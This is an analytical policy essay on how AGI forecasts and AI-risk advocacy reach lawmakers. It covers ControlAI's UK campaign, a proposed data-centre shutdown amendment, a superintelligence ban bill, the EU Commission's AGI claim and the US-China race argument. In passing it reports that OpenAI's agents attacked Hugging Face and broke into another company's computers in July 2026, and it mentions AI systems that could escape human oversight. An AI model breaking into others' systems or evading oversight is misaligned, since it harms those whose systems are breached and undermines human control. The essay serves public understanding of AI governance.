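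Many lawmakers could easily support the request for regulation because Labour had promised it before winning the 2024 election. Labour MPs could sign without opposing their party, and opposition MPs could sign to embarrass it. ControlAI wanted much more. García Martínez writes that the briefings turned to the case for a prohibition as lawmakers came to understand the issue. *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (December 2025), an article in the Labour-supporting outlet LabourList, argued that the party should keep its promise by making the pursuit of superintelligence illegal. The 125 signatures are good evidence of support for regulation, but they don't show that 125 lawmakers would vote for a ban.

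### How the campaign compares with others

The assessment compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and judged it among the fastest and most efficient. Its writers declare a conflict of interest, because they belong to Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI and was founded with help from some of its staff. ControlAI had the chance to comment on the draft, and the assessment ends by recommending that donors give ControlAI more money.

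Two of the eight campaigns gathered pledges from local councillors or voters, so they are poor comparisons for recruitment in Parliament. The yearly rates below are the assessment's totals for the other six campaigns and for ControlAI, each divided by the number of years it covers.

| Campaign | Supporters | Time | Supporters per year | Staff working on Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | 94 | about 3 |
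| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask (climate law) | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 118 | 10 to 20 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 MPs | 12 months | 87 | 3 to 5 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill) | 246 MPs and peers | 5.5 years | 45 | 1 to 2 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group (against net zero policies) | about 50 MPs | 3 years | 17 | 0.5 to 2, informal |
| Conservative Environment Network | over 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years | 9 | 3 to 5 |
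| Results UK (anti-poverty charity) | over 375 parliamentarians | 40 years | 9 | 6 to 8 |

ControlAI ranks second on speed, with 94 lawmakers signing a year, but the ranking depends on which lawmakers one counts. Without the devolved legislatures, the rate falls to about 70 a year. Counting only MPs, it is about 35, well under half the rate of the People's Pledge. The assessment also measures from December 2024, although García Martínez says she began asking lawmakers to sign that September. Measuring from September would reduce the overall rate to 75 a year.

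The efficiency claim is even weaker. ControlAI gained about 31 supporters a year for each person working on Parliament, while Zero Hour, the closest match according to the assessment, gained between 22 and 45.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to ControlAI, because it leaves out that hardly anyone in Parliament had heard of its issue. Zero Hour, by contrast, started after Parliament had adopted a net zero target. The People's Pledge had Boris Johnson's signature within ten days, and polls already showed 61% support for a referendum. Signing ControlAI's statement was also a bigger commitment than adding a name to the parliamentary motion used by the Big Ask. But the Big Ask ended with the Climate Change Act of 2008, about three and a half years after its launch, and ControlAI has not yet changed a law.

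### Why lawmakers signed

ControlAI mostly credits persuasion. A success rate of nearly half is high for strangers, especially with such an alarming message. García Martínez found that party mattered less than she expected. She noticed bigger differences between lawmakers with a background in computing, an interest in environmental problems or a child working in technology and those without. However, the conversion rate excludes lawmakers who ignored the invitation, and those who accept a meeting are probably more open to the subject.

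The influence of colleagues who had already signed has better support, because it can explain both the faster growth after 40 to 50 names and some of the signatures that did not result from briefings. Emails from constituents explain much less. ControlAI's British subscribers sent more than 10,000, but the assessment attributes only five to ten signatures to them, and most of the emails were sent after mid-2025.

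Visible progress in AI probably helped too. García Martínez mentions the speed of change and says that sexualised deepfakes made some parliamentarians doubt that existing laws were adequate. The most dramatic event, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, came too late to explain the campaign's 125 signatures. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who leads the campaign's public case, told Ahmed that she could not believe how far down the news she had to scroll to find the attack. Her complaint suggests that the attack did not persuade many people by itself, but it gave existing supporters a strong new argument.

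### Two debates in the Lords

ControlAI's supporters first raised superintelligence at length in two House of Lords debates in January 2026. In the debate on 8 January, which Lord Fairfax had secured, one peer asked the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence "poses an extinction threat to humanity", to prevent its development in Britain and to seek an international ban. The speech, republished on the website Parallel Parliament (2026), went well beyond the campaign statement by asking the government to state as fact what signatories had only attributed to experts.

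Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, opened the second debate on 29 January by asking what plans the government had for an international moratorium. He thanked the campaign ControlAI in the chamber "for the support it is giving me" (Parallel Parliament, 2026), an unusually clear attribution.

A minister must respond to such debates, but they have no legal force, and there is little sign that these two changed the government's position. In November 2025 Baroness Lloyd had told peers in a written answer that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about AGI and superintelligence but that ministers must take the possibility seriously (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). When peers asked about AI legislation in July 2026, the government talked about economic growth, a forthcoming bill on regulation and the work of its AI Security Institute (Westminster Brief, *Artificial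 Intelligence*, 2026).

### The "kill switch" amendment

In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports the campaign, proposed an amendment to a government bill on cyber security. ControlAI helped draft it, and 11 other MPs backed it, including two Conservatives. The text of this new clause, known as NC12, is in UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. It would allow regulations that let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre, or of AI systems running there, in an emergency. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

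- Something has compromised the security or operation of a computer network that the law covers.
- An AI system that a data centre uses or deploys caused the compromise or contributed to it.
- The compromise poses a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption of essential services or severe harm to human life.

The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days. Data centre operators would have to install the equipment needed for a shutdown and practise using it, and could ask the High Court to cancel an order.

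ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* presents NC12 as a possible first legal definition of superintelligence, but the clause does not define the term. It mentions superintelligence only at the end, in a requirement that ministers publish a report every six months on possible causes of AI emergencies. One listed cause is the development of systems that can escape human oversight and threaten national security, "including systems described as 'superintelligent AI'". The phrase gives an example of a dangerous system, and the shutdown power would work the same way without it.

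The clause also has a gap, because it covers AI systems only once they are available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to essential services. A company's unreleased test model would apparently fall outside it, even if the model broke into another company's computers, as OpenAI's agents did in July. The shutdown power could stop a harmful product already in wide use, but it would not stop a company from training a dangerous one.

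MPs debated the bill on 16 June. According to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, they voted on three proposed changes, rejected them all, and then passed the bill. NC12 was not one of the three, so it was not voted on and is not in the version sent to the Lords.

In July, senior lawmakers complained that the UK cyber bill had an "AI-shaped hole" (Howse 2026, *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn*). In early September, peers called for an emergency shutdown power, which they saw as a "vital safety net" (Fadilpašić 2026, *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*). This fits Kingdon's account of policy windows, because the proposal already existed when an attack in July made the problem easier to see.

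The government rejected the idea within days. According to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), it argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if people elsewhere could still use or develop it. This is a good argument against expecting a British switch to stop a system running abroad, but a much weaker one against NC12's main case, in which an AI system in a British data centre is damaging British services and turning it off would stop the damage.

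Ministers then introduced their own amendment to the same bill on 19 October. It is meant to help the government learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, and detailed rules are to follow after consultation with industry (Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). Smith (2026) writes in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the amendment would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products.

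ControlAI may have helped bring this about, but the evidence is weak. The government adopted neither the shutdown power nor the reference to superintelligence. UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* mentions a closer match, a proposal by Lord Clement-Jones to give the AI Security Institute powers of inspection and enforcement. ControlAI names him among its supporters, but he had worked on AI policy for years before the campaign began. The July attack would have given ministers a reason to want inspection powers even if nobody had briefed them on extinction.

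### The bill to ban superintelligence

The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill contains the measures ControlAI had wanted from the start. The group wrote it with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The group's website invited any parliamentarian willing to "table our bill" to get in touch. Sobel presented the bill to the Commons on 8 September 2026, the day Coxon resigned from Anthropic.

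Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* describes a bill that would prohibit the development of superintelligence in Britain, restrict the work that leads up to it, and create criminal offences with possible fines or prison sentences. The bill would also oblige the government to seek a global ban, which partly answers the objection that a national rule cannot stop development elsewhere.

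The bill covers systems that could seriously damage Britain's security because they can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" human authorities. This definition avoids the question of whether a machine is smarter than a person, which is a problem for the American bill from Sanders and Casar. But a regulator would have to decide whether a system could defeat the authorities before anyone had built it. "Circumvent" could also cover much ordinary hacking software, although the requirement of serious damage to national security would exclude most of it.

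The word "extinction", which ControlAI had refused to drop from its statement, does not appear in NC12, and the bill's definition depends on damage to national security. Sobel told MPs that superintelligent AI would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres" and that the country needed to "take back control", the slogan of the campaign to leave the European Union. Berger told Ahmed she wanted serious investment in British AI as well as recognition of the threat. The warning about human survival had by then become partly an argument about British independence. That argument gives lawmakers who doubt the extinction forecast a reason to support the bill, but some of them may want Britain to build the more powerful AI that ControlAI hopes to restrict.

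The bill is very unlikely to become law. It is a private member's bill, meaning one introduced by an MP who is not a minister, and these rarely pass without government support. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reports that ministers did not consider a ban the "right approach", though they were exploring narrower measures on national security. Sobel seems to have wanted to put pressure on the government. In an article that summer, Sobel wrote that it would have to "reckon with the threats on our doorstep" and should put AI safety on the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027.

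### Hearings in Canada

ControlAI has used the same method in Canada, where one staff member met about 100 lawmakers in roughly nine months. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, posting as Andrea (2026), says this work led to a series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk and superintelligence. Miotti and a colleague testified, as did Malo Bourgon of MIRI, Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, and David Krueger.

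The hearings are good evidence that lawmakers heard the group's argument, because they put it on the parliamentary record and let members question it, but they have no legal force. The claim that ControlAI brought them about comes from ControlAI and its allies. The witnesses Miotti lists all hold safety-oriented views, though the list is incomplete and the committees may also have heard from sceptics. ControlAI has since started a Canadian campaign for a ban.

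### One-sided briefings and the reply

Critics can object that this method takes advantage of busy offices, and much in ControlAI's own accounts supports them. García Martínez writes that British lawmakers typically have two to five staff, must cover a huge range of subjects and have no time to look for technical papers. Miotti writes that the group often meets lawmakers who have never heard of the risks and leave as supporters. These lawmakers have heard only one side of a disputed forecast and have publicly endorsed a text that does not mention the dispute.

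ControlAI's defenders reply that AI companies have far more access. The assessment found that industry voices outnumbered others by almost nine to one in ministers' AI meetings at the department responsible for the technology. That imbalance is a strong reason for campaigners to speak up, but it doesn't quite answer the objection, because the companies were meeting ministers while ControlAI concentrated on ordinary MPs and peers. Companies' meetings with ministers do not better inform an MP who hears about superintelligence only from ControlAI.

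A better defence is that ControlAI works publicly. It publishes its statement, its supporters' names and its draft bill, and García Martínez insists on giving every party the same message. Anyone who thinks a lawmaker has been misled can see what the lawmaker signed, which is rarely possible after a private meeting between a minister and a company.

The group could answer most of the objection by waiting between briefing lawmakers and asking them to sign. In that time, a lawmaker could read one of the impartial briefings that Parliament's Office of Science and Technology writes for members, or talk to a sceptical researcher. Some would probably decide not to sign, but the remaining signatures would be much better evidence that the argument had persuaded the signers.

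## Company executives' predictions in hearings, speeches and plans

ControlAI's staff had to approach MPs and peers one at a time, often as strangers, whereas ministers and legislators invite the heads of AI companies. The executives also talk often about AGI to investors, customers and journalists, so an official who wants to know what is coming can repeat what an executive has already said publicly.

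*Closing the AI Hype Gap* (2026), by the management writers Hamel and Zanini, collects several executives' statements about AI. Sam Altman wrote in early 2025 that he was "confident" OpenAI knew how to build AGI. In May 2025 Dario Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, made a similar prediction a month later. Farley knows Ford's hiring plans, but Ford does not build advanced AI models, so an official would be wrong to count his prediction as a second expert opinion on what those models will do.

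Promises like these also help pay for the research. Hendrix (2026) argues in *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype* that the trillions of dollars investors are putting into AI both require hype and produce more of it. Some of these investors also give money to political campaigns, but executives can influence officials without spending anything on elections.

### Who gets the meetings

The most detailed count of this access in Britain is in the assessment of ControlAI's campaign that lgonza co-wrote, which uses government disclosures of ministers' meetings. From the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025, ministers held at least 530 AI-related meetings with the industry. Of these, 314, or about five a week, were at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, where industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings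 at the department, while everyone from outside the industry had 28 in total.

The writers are allies of ControlAI, and their appeal for donations to it looks more urgent if its opponents dominate ministers' meetings. But the disclosures are public, so anyone can repeat the count. The writers say the true number of contacts is higher, because nobody publishes companies' conversations with special advisers or ordinary MPs. They also say that meetings do not prove undue influence.

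Some details of the count are unclear, though not enough to turn the nine-to-one ratio into an even balance. If the 28 outside voices are the smaller side of the ratio, industry had about 244, for a total of 272, which leaves some of the 314 meetings unexplained. The industry column also includes organisations described as "pro-AI", a broader group than companies trying to build AGI.

The larger problem is that a minister may have met Google about data centres, copyright or school software rather than AGI. The figures show only who had the chance to tell ministers about AGI, so they are weaker evidence than a record of what was said.

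Amodei and the heads of other leading AI companies joined the G7 leaders for a working lunch in France in June 2026, according to Euronews (2026). Ursula von der Leyen addressed him and the other guests. About 13 months earlier, she had given a budget speech for which her staff cited Amodei as a source.

### What senators took from the witnesses

Transcripts of public hearings let researchers compare what executives said with what legislators repeated. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) made this comparison for six hearings on the "Oversight of AI", which a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal held in 2023 and 2024. Leach sorted the 21 witnesses by the interests they represented, read 15 hours of testimony, marked passages of up to six lines and grouped them into themes.

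Leach found that industry witnesses and senators shared the assumptions that AI would bring enormous benefits, that nobody could stop its development, and that American companies defended American values.

The clearest example of a lost caveat concerns AI's benefits. At the first hearing, Altman said OpenAI wanted to build tools that could one day help with climate change and curing cancer, then added, "Our current systems aren't yet capable of doing these things." Blumenthal heard that caveat in person, but at the second hearing he gave curing cancer and helping to stop climate change as examples of AI's "enormously productive uses" without a similar warning. He may not have got the examples from Altman, since people who promote AI often mention cancer and climate.

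Leach's evidence that these assumptions came from the industry is less convincing. Leach quotes Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, saying that the AI genie is "already out of the bottle", followed by Senator Cory Booker using the same image. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker cannot have got the image from Dally's testimony. Leach also presents Senator Chris Coons as taking up the industry's link between AI and American values. But Coons spoke at the first hearing too, and two of the four industry witnesses quoted on the subject testified only at later hearings, so he may have held his view already.

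The industry's share of the witnesses was also smaller than Leach suggests. The paper's abstract describes them as overwhelmingly representing the technology industry, and the text gives ten industry representatives among sixteen participants, but its list has 21 witnesses, only eight of them classed purely as industry. Three of those eight ran smaller companies and came to discuss election deepfakes. The other five were Altman, Amodei and representatives of IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia. Some other witnesses had worked for AI companies but came as critics, including Helen Toner, the former OpenAI board member.

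Stuart Russell, an academic at Berkeley who had signed the letter calling for a pause, told senators that AGI would be worth at least $14 quadrillion. Leach calculates that this is 222 times the value of the US stock market, and notes that Russell did not explain the figure at the hearing.

Leach writes from the critical framing and gives examples of each theme without counting how often it appeared, so a reader with other views might have picked different passages. Leach also concludes that AI will never live up to the promises made for it, which is itself speculative.

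Its most important argument for policy is that belief in inevitability discouraged senators from trying to slow AI down. Blumenthal said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the industry to a gold rush. But he also proposed licensing AI developers, so he evidently still wanted controls. The hearings are good evidence that executives helped set the terms of the discussion, but much weaker evidence that they determined what senators wanted to do.

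### How "some expect" became "we expect"

The European Commission's prediction is easier to trace because its wording is recorded in three official texts from about 14 weeks in 2025. Von der Leyen gave the first, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, in Paris in February. The Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) followed on 9 April, and von der Leyen gave her budget speech on 20 May.

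| Text | Who expects it | What they expect | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris speech, February | "Some" | models that "approach human reasoning" | within a year |
| AI Continent plan, April | nobody named | a leap towards AGI "matching human capabilities" | the next generation of models |
| Budget speech, May | "we" | AI that will "approach human reasoning" | "next year" |

The Paris version was accurate, since some people did expect this, and a listener could ask who they were. By May it had become the Commission's own expectation, and the deadline had moved from February 2026 to any time in 2026. Nobody has published the drafts of the budget speech, so outsiders cannot tell whether an adviser deliberately strengthened the claim or a speechwriter just shortened it.

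Von der Leyen also strengthened her case in the budget speech by saying that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we" expected AI to reach human reasoning by 2050. She gave no source for that date either. It is plausible for the time, since Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI in early 2020 was about 2050, but researchers already disagreed widely.

Combs reports that when the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) asked where the claim had come from, the Commission eventually supplied the names and quotations it had relied on. Scientists then wrote to von der Leyen, naming Amodei, Altman and Jensen Huang as her basis for the claim and dismissing their remarks as "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology" (the text is in peberanek's Czech-language blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)*). The scientists left out Yoshua Bengio and the scientific literature, which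 the Commission had also cited, and so made the case against the Commission look simpler than it was.

The ICCL's complaint about ChatGPT concerned at least one link in the Commission's reply, according to RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT*. The Commission responded that its staff use AI responsibly and that "there is always human oversight". Someone may have used the chatbot to find a web address for a statement they already knew, or to look for evidence only after the ICCL asked.

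The letter's signatories included specialists in psychology, ethics and sociology as well as computer science, according to CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims*. They wanted a retraction, and they wanted von der Leyen to check companies' claims more carefully and seek impartial evidence. MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025) changed the wording again, reporting that she had said AI would "reach" human-level reasoning when she had said "approach". The Commission's denial that it was predicting human-level AI was therefore consistent with the wording of the speech, but its spokesperson did not defend the claim she had made.

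### The AI Continent plan

The plan came out about six weeks before the budget speech, so its wording cannot have come from the speech. The plan's sentence about AGI appears in the section on "AI gigafactories", which are planned computing centres with more than 100,000 advanced AI processors each, at least four times as many as the largest existing EU sites. The Commission wanted to raise €20 billion for up to five of them. A later passage on helping companies expand also mentions progress towards AGI.

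The plan uses the claim as part of its case for spending money, but the claim is much less likely to have affected what the Commission proposed. Von der Leyen had already announced the gigafactories in Paris, where she compared them to CERN, the physics laboratory in Geneva, and said companies of every size should have access to computing power. The plan also cites competition with other regions and the danger, exposed by the pandemic, of relying on foreign suppliers, so the Commission could have made the same proposal without the claim about AGI.

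The timetable also suggests that the prediction helped the Commission present its plans without changing them much. The AI Continent Action Plan scheduled the formal call for gigafactories for the end of 2025. A year after its publication, the EU had 19 of the smaller "AI factories", but the gigafactories were still "coming soon", according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Continent Action Plan delivers major milestones*. If the Commission had organised its work around human-level reasoning in 2026, it would probably have moved faster.

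Like the Commission, Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, borrowed from executives. Shrishak and Birhane quote him as saying that machines now surpass humans in intelligence, in a speech in which he endorsed Huang. His claim was stronger than von der Leyen's because he said this had already happened.

### "Unscientific and inaccurate"

The scientists called von der Leyen's statement "unscientific and inaccurate". The first criticism still looks fair, but the second does not.

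Her sources were inadequate for a claim made in the Commission's name, partly because the executives benefit from high expectations of AI. Huang has an unusually direct interest in EU policy on gigafactories because he sells the processors they need. The four also did not share a definition of what was coming. Salvaggio quotes Amodei describing a system "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" in most relevant fields, which would be far more capable than one approaching human reasoning.

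The Commission had other people it could have asked. Its Scientific Advice Mechanism brings in researchers nominated by Europe's academies, and they advised it on the use of AI in science in 2024, according to ALLEA's *We Need a New European Institute for AI in Science*. That procedure is far too slow for one line in a speech, but someone on the technical staff of the Commission's AI Office could have checked the sentence in an afternoon. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that by 2026 the office employed more than 140 people, over 40 of them in a safety unit where most had technical backgrounds.

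The simplest correction would have been to keep the words "some expect" and say who they were. RAND Europe's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* takes the possibility seriously without overstating it. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work, and calls it plausible that this will arrive between 2030 and 2040 or even earlier, with substantial uncertainty. A seven-year budget would need to be flexible under that forecast too, so more careful wording would not have weakened von der Leyen's case.

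Von der Leyen's prediction was nevertheless reasonable. She said only that AI would "approach" human reasoning, and by late 2026 that was a reasonable description of the best models. Critics can still argue that the AI agents of 2026, which find and exploit software flaws without human help, reason differently from people or make mistakes that no person would.

### What the AAAI survey measured

The strongest evidence on the critics' side was the survey of 475 researchers that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, had published two months before the budget speech. In it, 76% doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI, and 77% preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits to pursuing AGI directly. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* highlights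 another result, that more than 60% thought human-like reasoning would need symbolic methods, in which programs work with explicit rules and logic.

The percentages in AAAI (2025) may be based on fewer than its 475 respondents. The survey let respondents choose which themes to answer questions on, and only 31% answered those on robots and other AI with a physical body. If the AGI questions were also optional, the 76% covers only the respondents who chose to answer them, and they may have felt more strongly about the subject than the rest.

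AAAI's report also suggests why academics might have been too cautious. According to the report, AI researchers learned to avoid speculating about the future after earlier booms ended in disappointment, and philosophers such as Nick Bostrom took over that role. Academics who remembered those failures had a professional reason to doubt predictions of rapid progress, which executives have a financial incentive to make.

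Progress since March 2025 has been much faster than a reader of the survey would have expected. This has not strictly refuted the view of the 76%, because developers did more than scale up the methods of early 2025. They also changed how they train models and gave the models tools and more time to work on each problem. Whether this counts as "current AI approaches" is partly a matter of definition. But officials needed to know how capable AI would be, whichever method succeeded, and the survey was a poor guide to that.

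### Marketing or inside knowledge?

One argument against relying on executives' predictions is that their job requires optimism. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030*, an article on an effective altruism forum, calls company heads "outrageously motivated" to predict early dates and points out that nobody relies on tobacco executives to say whether tobacco is safe. The commenter also cites Elon Musk's forecasts for Tesla and SpaceX, which have usually been much too optimistic.

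Tobacco executives denied that their product was dangerous, while several AI executives say theirs could be catastrophic, which weakens the comparison between them. AAAI's report repeats the worry that companies stress extreme outcomes to seem important and distract from present harms, but asks whether they "really benefit from a narrative that their technology will end humanity". Jacob Coxon wrote that senior people at Anthropic and OpenAI sounded calmer in public than in private, which also counts against the idea that executives exaggerate everything.

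Executives also see results from models months before outsiders can use them, and they know how much computing power their companies have ordered. Regulators have felt the disadvantage of lacking such information. In May 2026 the European Commission publicly welcomed OpenAI's offer of access to GPT-5.5 and said it wanted the same for Anthropic's Mythos, which Anthropic had not yet agreed to provide (Agence Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI’s intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026)).

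When the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in October 2026, he found that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, while most other groups had expected far too little progress. But outsiders can do well on narrow questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared the median survey answers with the year's results. Respondents predicted a best score of 40% on FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard mathematics problems, and the actual score was 40.7%. Their prediction for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was 20 points too low. Epoch AI called their prediction for simple computer tasks "fairly close", but it later corrected the result from 66.3% to 72.6%, which increased the miss from about 6 points to about 13.

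These results suggest that officials should trust executives more on some subjects than on others. Amodei can probably predict what Anthropic's next model will do better than any academic can. But his unemployment forecast also depends on how quickly employers adopt AI and what displaced workers do next, and labour economists know more about that than he does. Hamel and Zanini reject such forecasts, citing a 2026 review by the International Center for Law and Economics, which found that most datasets showed little evidence of economy-wide job losses from AI. Their rejection is premature because Amodei's five-year forecast runs until May 2030, but so far officials have no reason in the data to prefer his number to an economist's.

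Altman's early-2025 statement is harder to use than either, because he said he was confident he knew how to build AGI but did not say when it would be finished. An official who took a date from it would be adding a forecast that Altman did not make there.

Inside knowledge is also most useful when someone outside the company can check it. If an executive says a model can break into software, a government with access to the model can test the claim instead of taking it on trust. Anthropic later offered Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency, which gave European officials a way to judge one of Amodei's claims. They had this opportunity only because the company chose to offer access.

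## The claim that the United States is racing China to AGI

Officials who doubt an executive's forecast of AGI may still act on it if they think China could get there first. Vance gave this reason for not committing to a pause, and senators from both parties raised it with Kokotajlo. The claim that the United States is racing China to AGI has four parts:

- AGI is near.
- AGI will give the country that has it a decisive advantage.
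- China is trying to build AGI with its government's backing.
- The first country to build AGI will keep its lead.

Supporting the first part requires forecasts from people with a track record. The second requires evidence that a lead in the laboratory would quickly bring better weapons or more wealth, since armies still have to build what AI systems design and learn to use it. The third requires signs of a deliberate national effort, such as orders from Chinese leaders or huge purchases of chips for a few developers. A general plan to lead the world in AI is not enough, because a government can want better factories and drones without trying to build AGI. The fourth depends on how hard it would be for a rival to copy or steal the system. The Soviet Union, for example, tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did.

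Someone who gave each of the claim's four parts a 70% chance of being true, and treated them as independent, would give the whole claim only a 24% chance. The parts are not independent, and even a 24% chance of falling behind for good might justify a lot of spending. But it is easy to accept the whole claim after hearing good evidence for one part.

### Aschenbrenner's version

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known version of this claim in "Situational Awareness" in June 2024. In its chapter on China, "The Free World Must Prevail," he argues that superintelligence would act like billions of automated scientists and produce a century of military progress in less than ten years. His main comparison is the Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's lost 292 soldiers, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000.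 He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that the country ahead could probably destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival used them.

The Gulf War shows that better weapons can win a war, but the coalition had spent years building those weapons and training people to use them. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to remove much of that delay, so his argument also depends on that forecast. His claim is about superintelligence, so it supports a race to AGI only if AGI soon leads to superintelligence.

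He was more careful about China's intentions than many people who later made the same argument. He wrote that Chinese models were at best comparable to those of second-tier American companies. He expected China to start a crash programme "if and when the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] wakes up to AGI", but did not say that one already existed. He thought China could then catch up by building power stations faster than the United States and stealing American algorithms. He also doubted that the leading country would automatically stay ahead, because American companies' security was so poor that China could steal whatever they invented.

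Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, noted in August 2024 that Aschenbrenner was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on his argument. This financial interest is a reason to check his claims, though the fund also suggests that he believed them.

### The commission's recommendation

Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) in 2000 to report on how trade with China affects national security. The USCC's *2024 Report to Congress*, published in November 2024, contains 32 recommendations. In the first, the commission asks Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The government would sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. The defence secretary would also give AI supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority in the system that determines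 which government orders suppliers fill first. The commission did not propose a budget or any safety conditions.

All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report, but the vote covered hundreds of pages, so it does not show how strongly each of them felt about AGI. Michael Kuiken, a former national security adviser to Senator Chuck Schumer, has said the most about where the idea came from. In ChinaTalk's podcast interview *The China Commission's Report*, he said that Cliff Sims and Jacob Helberg had worked on it with him. Helberg was also an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, a software company that sells AI to the military.

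On the day the report came out, Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The journalist Garrison Lovely looked for evidence of this in the report's 793 pages. He wrote in the Obsolete article *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* that he found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in passages recommending that the United States build it. Helberg did not reply to his request for comment.

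The chapter behind the recommendation, the USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), contains plenty of evidence about Chinese AI in general. The commission cited an estimate that China had invested more than $150 billion in its chip industry since 2014. It also described the "AI+" initiative, a plan to spread AI through the economy, and Chinese military contracts for AI, mostly for autonomous vehicles and surveillance. But it judged that the United States led in AI models, advanced chips and total computing power. Alibaba's chairman had said that Chinese firms were at least two years behind. This evidence strongly suggests that Beijing wanted a strong AI industry, but it does not show that Beijing was trying to build AGI.

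The commission also receives classified briefings, so its members may have known more than they published. Kuiken's account suggests he did not rely on secret evidence of a Chinese AGI programme. In Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), he recalled telling the other commissioners to assume that "we are going to be surprised at how advanced China is". He did not want to wait for the intelligence agencies to discover that China was ahead.

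Kuiken's argument for acting as a precaution is reasonable, since the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, years earlier than most American officials expected. But an argument for acting without evidence cannot support Helberg's statement that the race was already happening.

Lovely also found mistakes that a technical reader would have caught. The commission wrote about "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and called OpenAI, a company, "a closed model". These errors are embarrassing but are not evidence about China. The commission's definition of AGI is a more serious problem because it contradicts itself. A system that only equalled people would meet the first half, but the second half requires it to beat the best human minds at every task, so Congress would have had no clear way to tell when the programme had succeeded.

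### Did Aschenbrenner shape the recommendation?

Many accounts assume that Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* influenced the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's recommendation that Congress fund an AGI program. The recommendation came five months after the essay, and both used the Manhattan Project as a comparison and gave competition with China as the reason for hurrying. The essay's chapter "The Project" predicted that the government would start its own AGI project once enough scientists and officials agreed that AGI was close, as it had with the atomic bomb.

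Other explanations fit the same facts. On 1 February 2024, four months before the essay appeared, Helberg opened a USCC hearing on the contest with China over new technologies, and the commission drew on it for its chapter. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* had already used the Manhattan Project comparison in 2023 to argue for government-backed research on making AI safe. Kuiken does not mention Aschenbrenner in either published interview, and he credits two fellow commissioners.

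The commissioners probably knew of such a widely read essay, but this is an inference. The recommendation has not been publicly attributed to the essay, and the ideas they share were common enough that the resemblance is weak evidence of influence. An early draft of the recommendation, or an interview in which a commissioner described reading the essay, would be much better evidence.

If the commissioners borrowed from Aschenbrenner, they left out his most important qualifications. Helberg said China was already racing, where Aschenbrenner had written "if and when." The recommendation also does not mention protecting AI companies from spies, though Aschenbrenner thought America would lose its lead without that protection.

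### How the recommendation became evidence

Other writers soon cited the recommendation to support their own proposals. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how the government might build superintelligence securely, lists it among "growing calls for deeper government involvement" and credits Aschenbrenner with bringing the idea to a wide audience. The report changes the commission's cautious phrase "Manhattan Project-like program" to "Manhattan Project for AGI", in quotation marks. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites the recommendation as a sign that the government may take control of AI development, and so as a reason to plan safety measures in advance.

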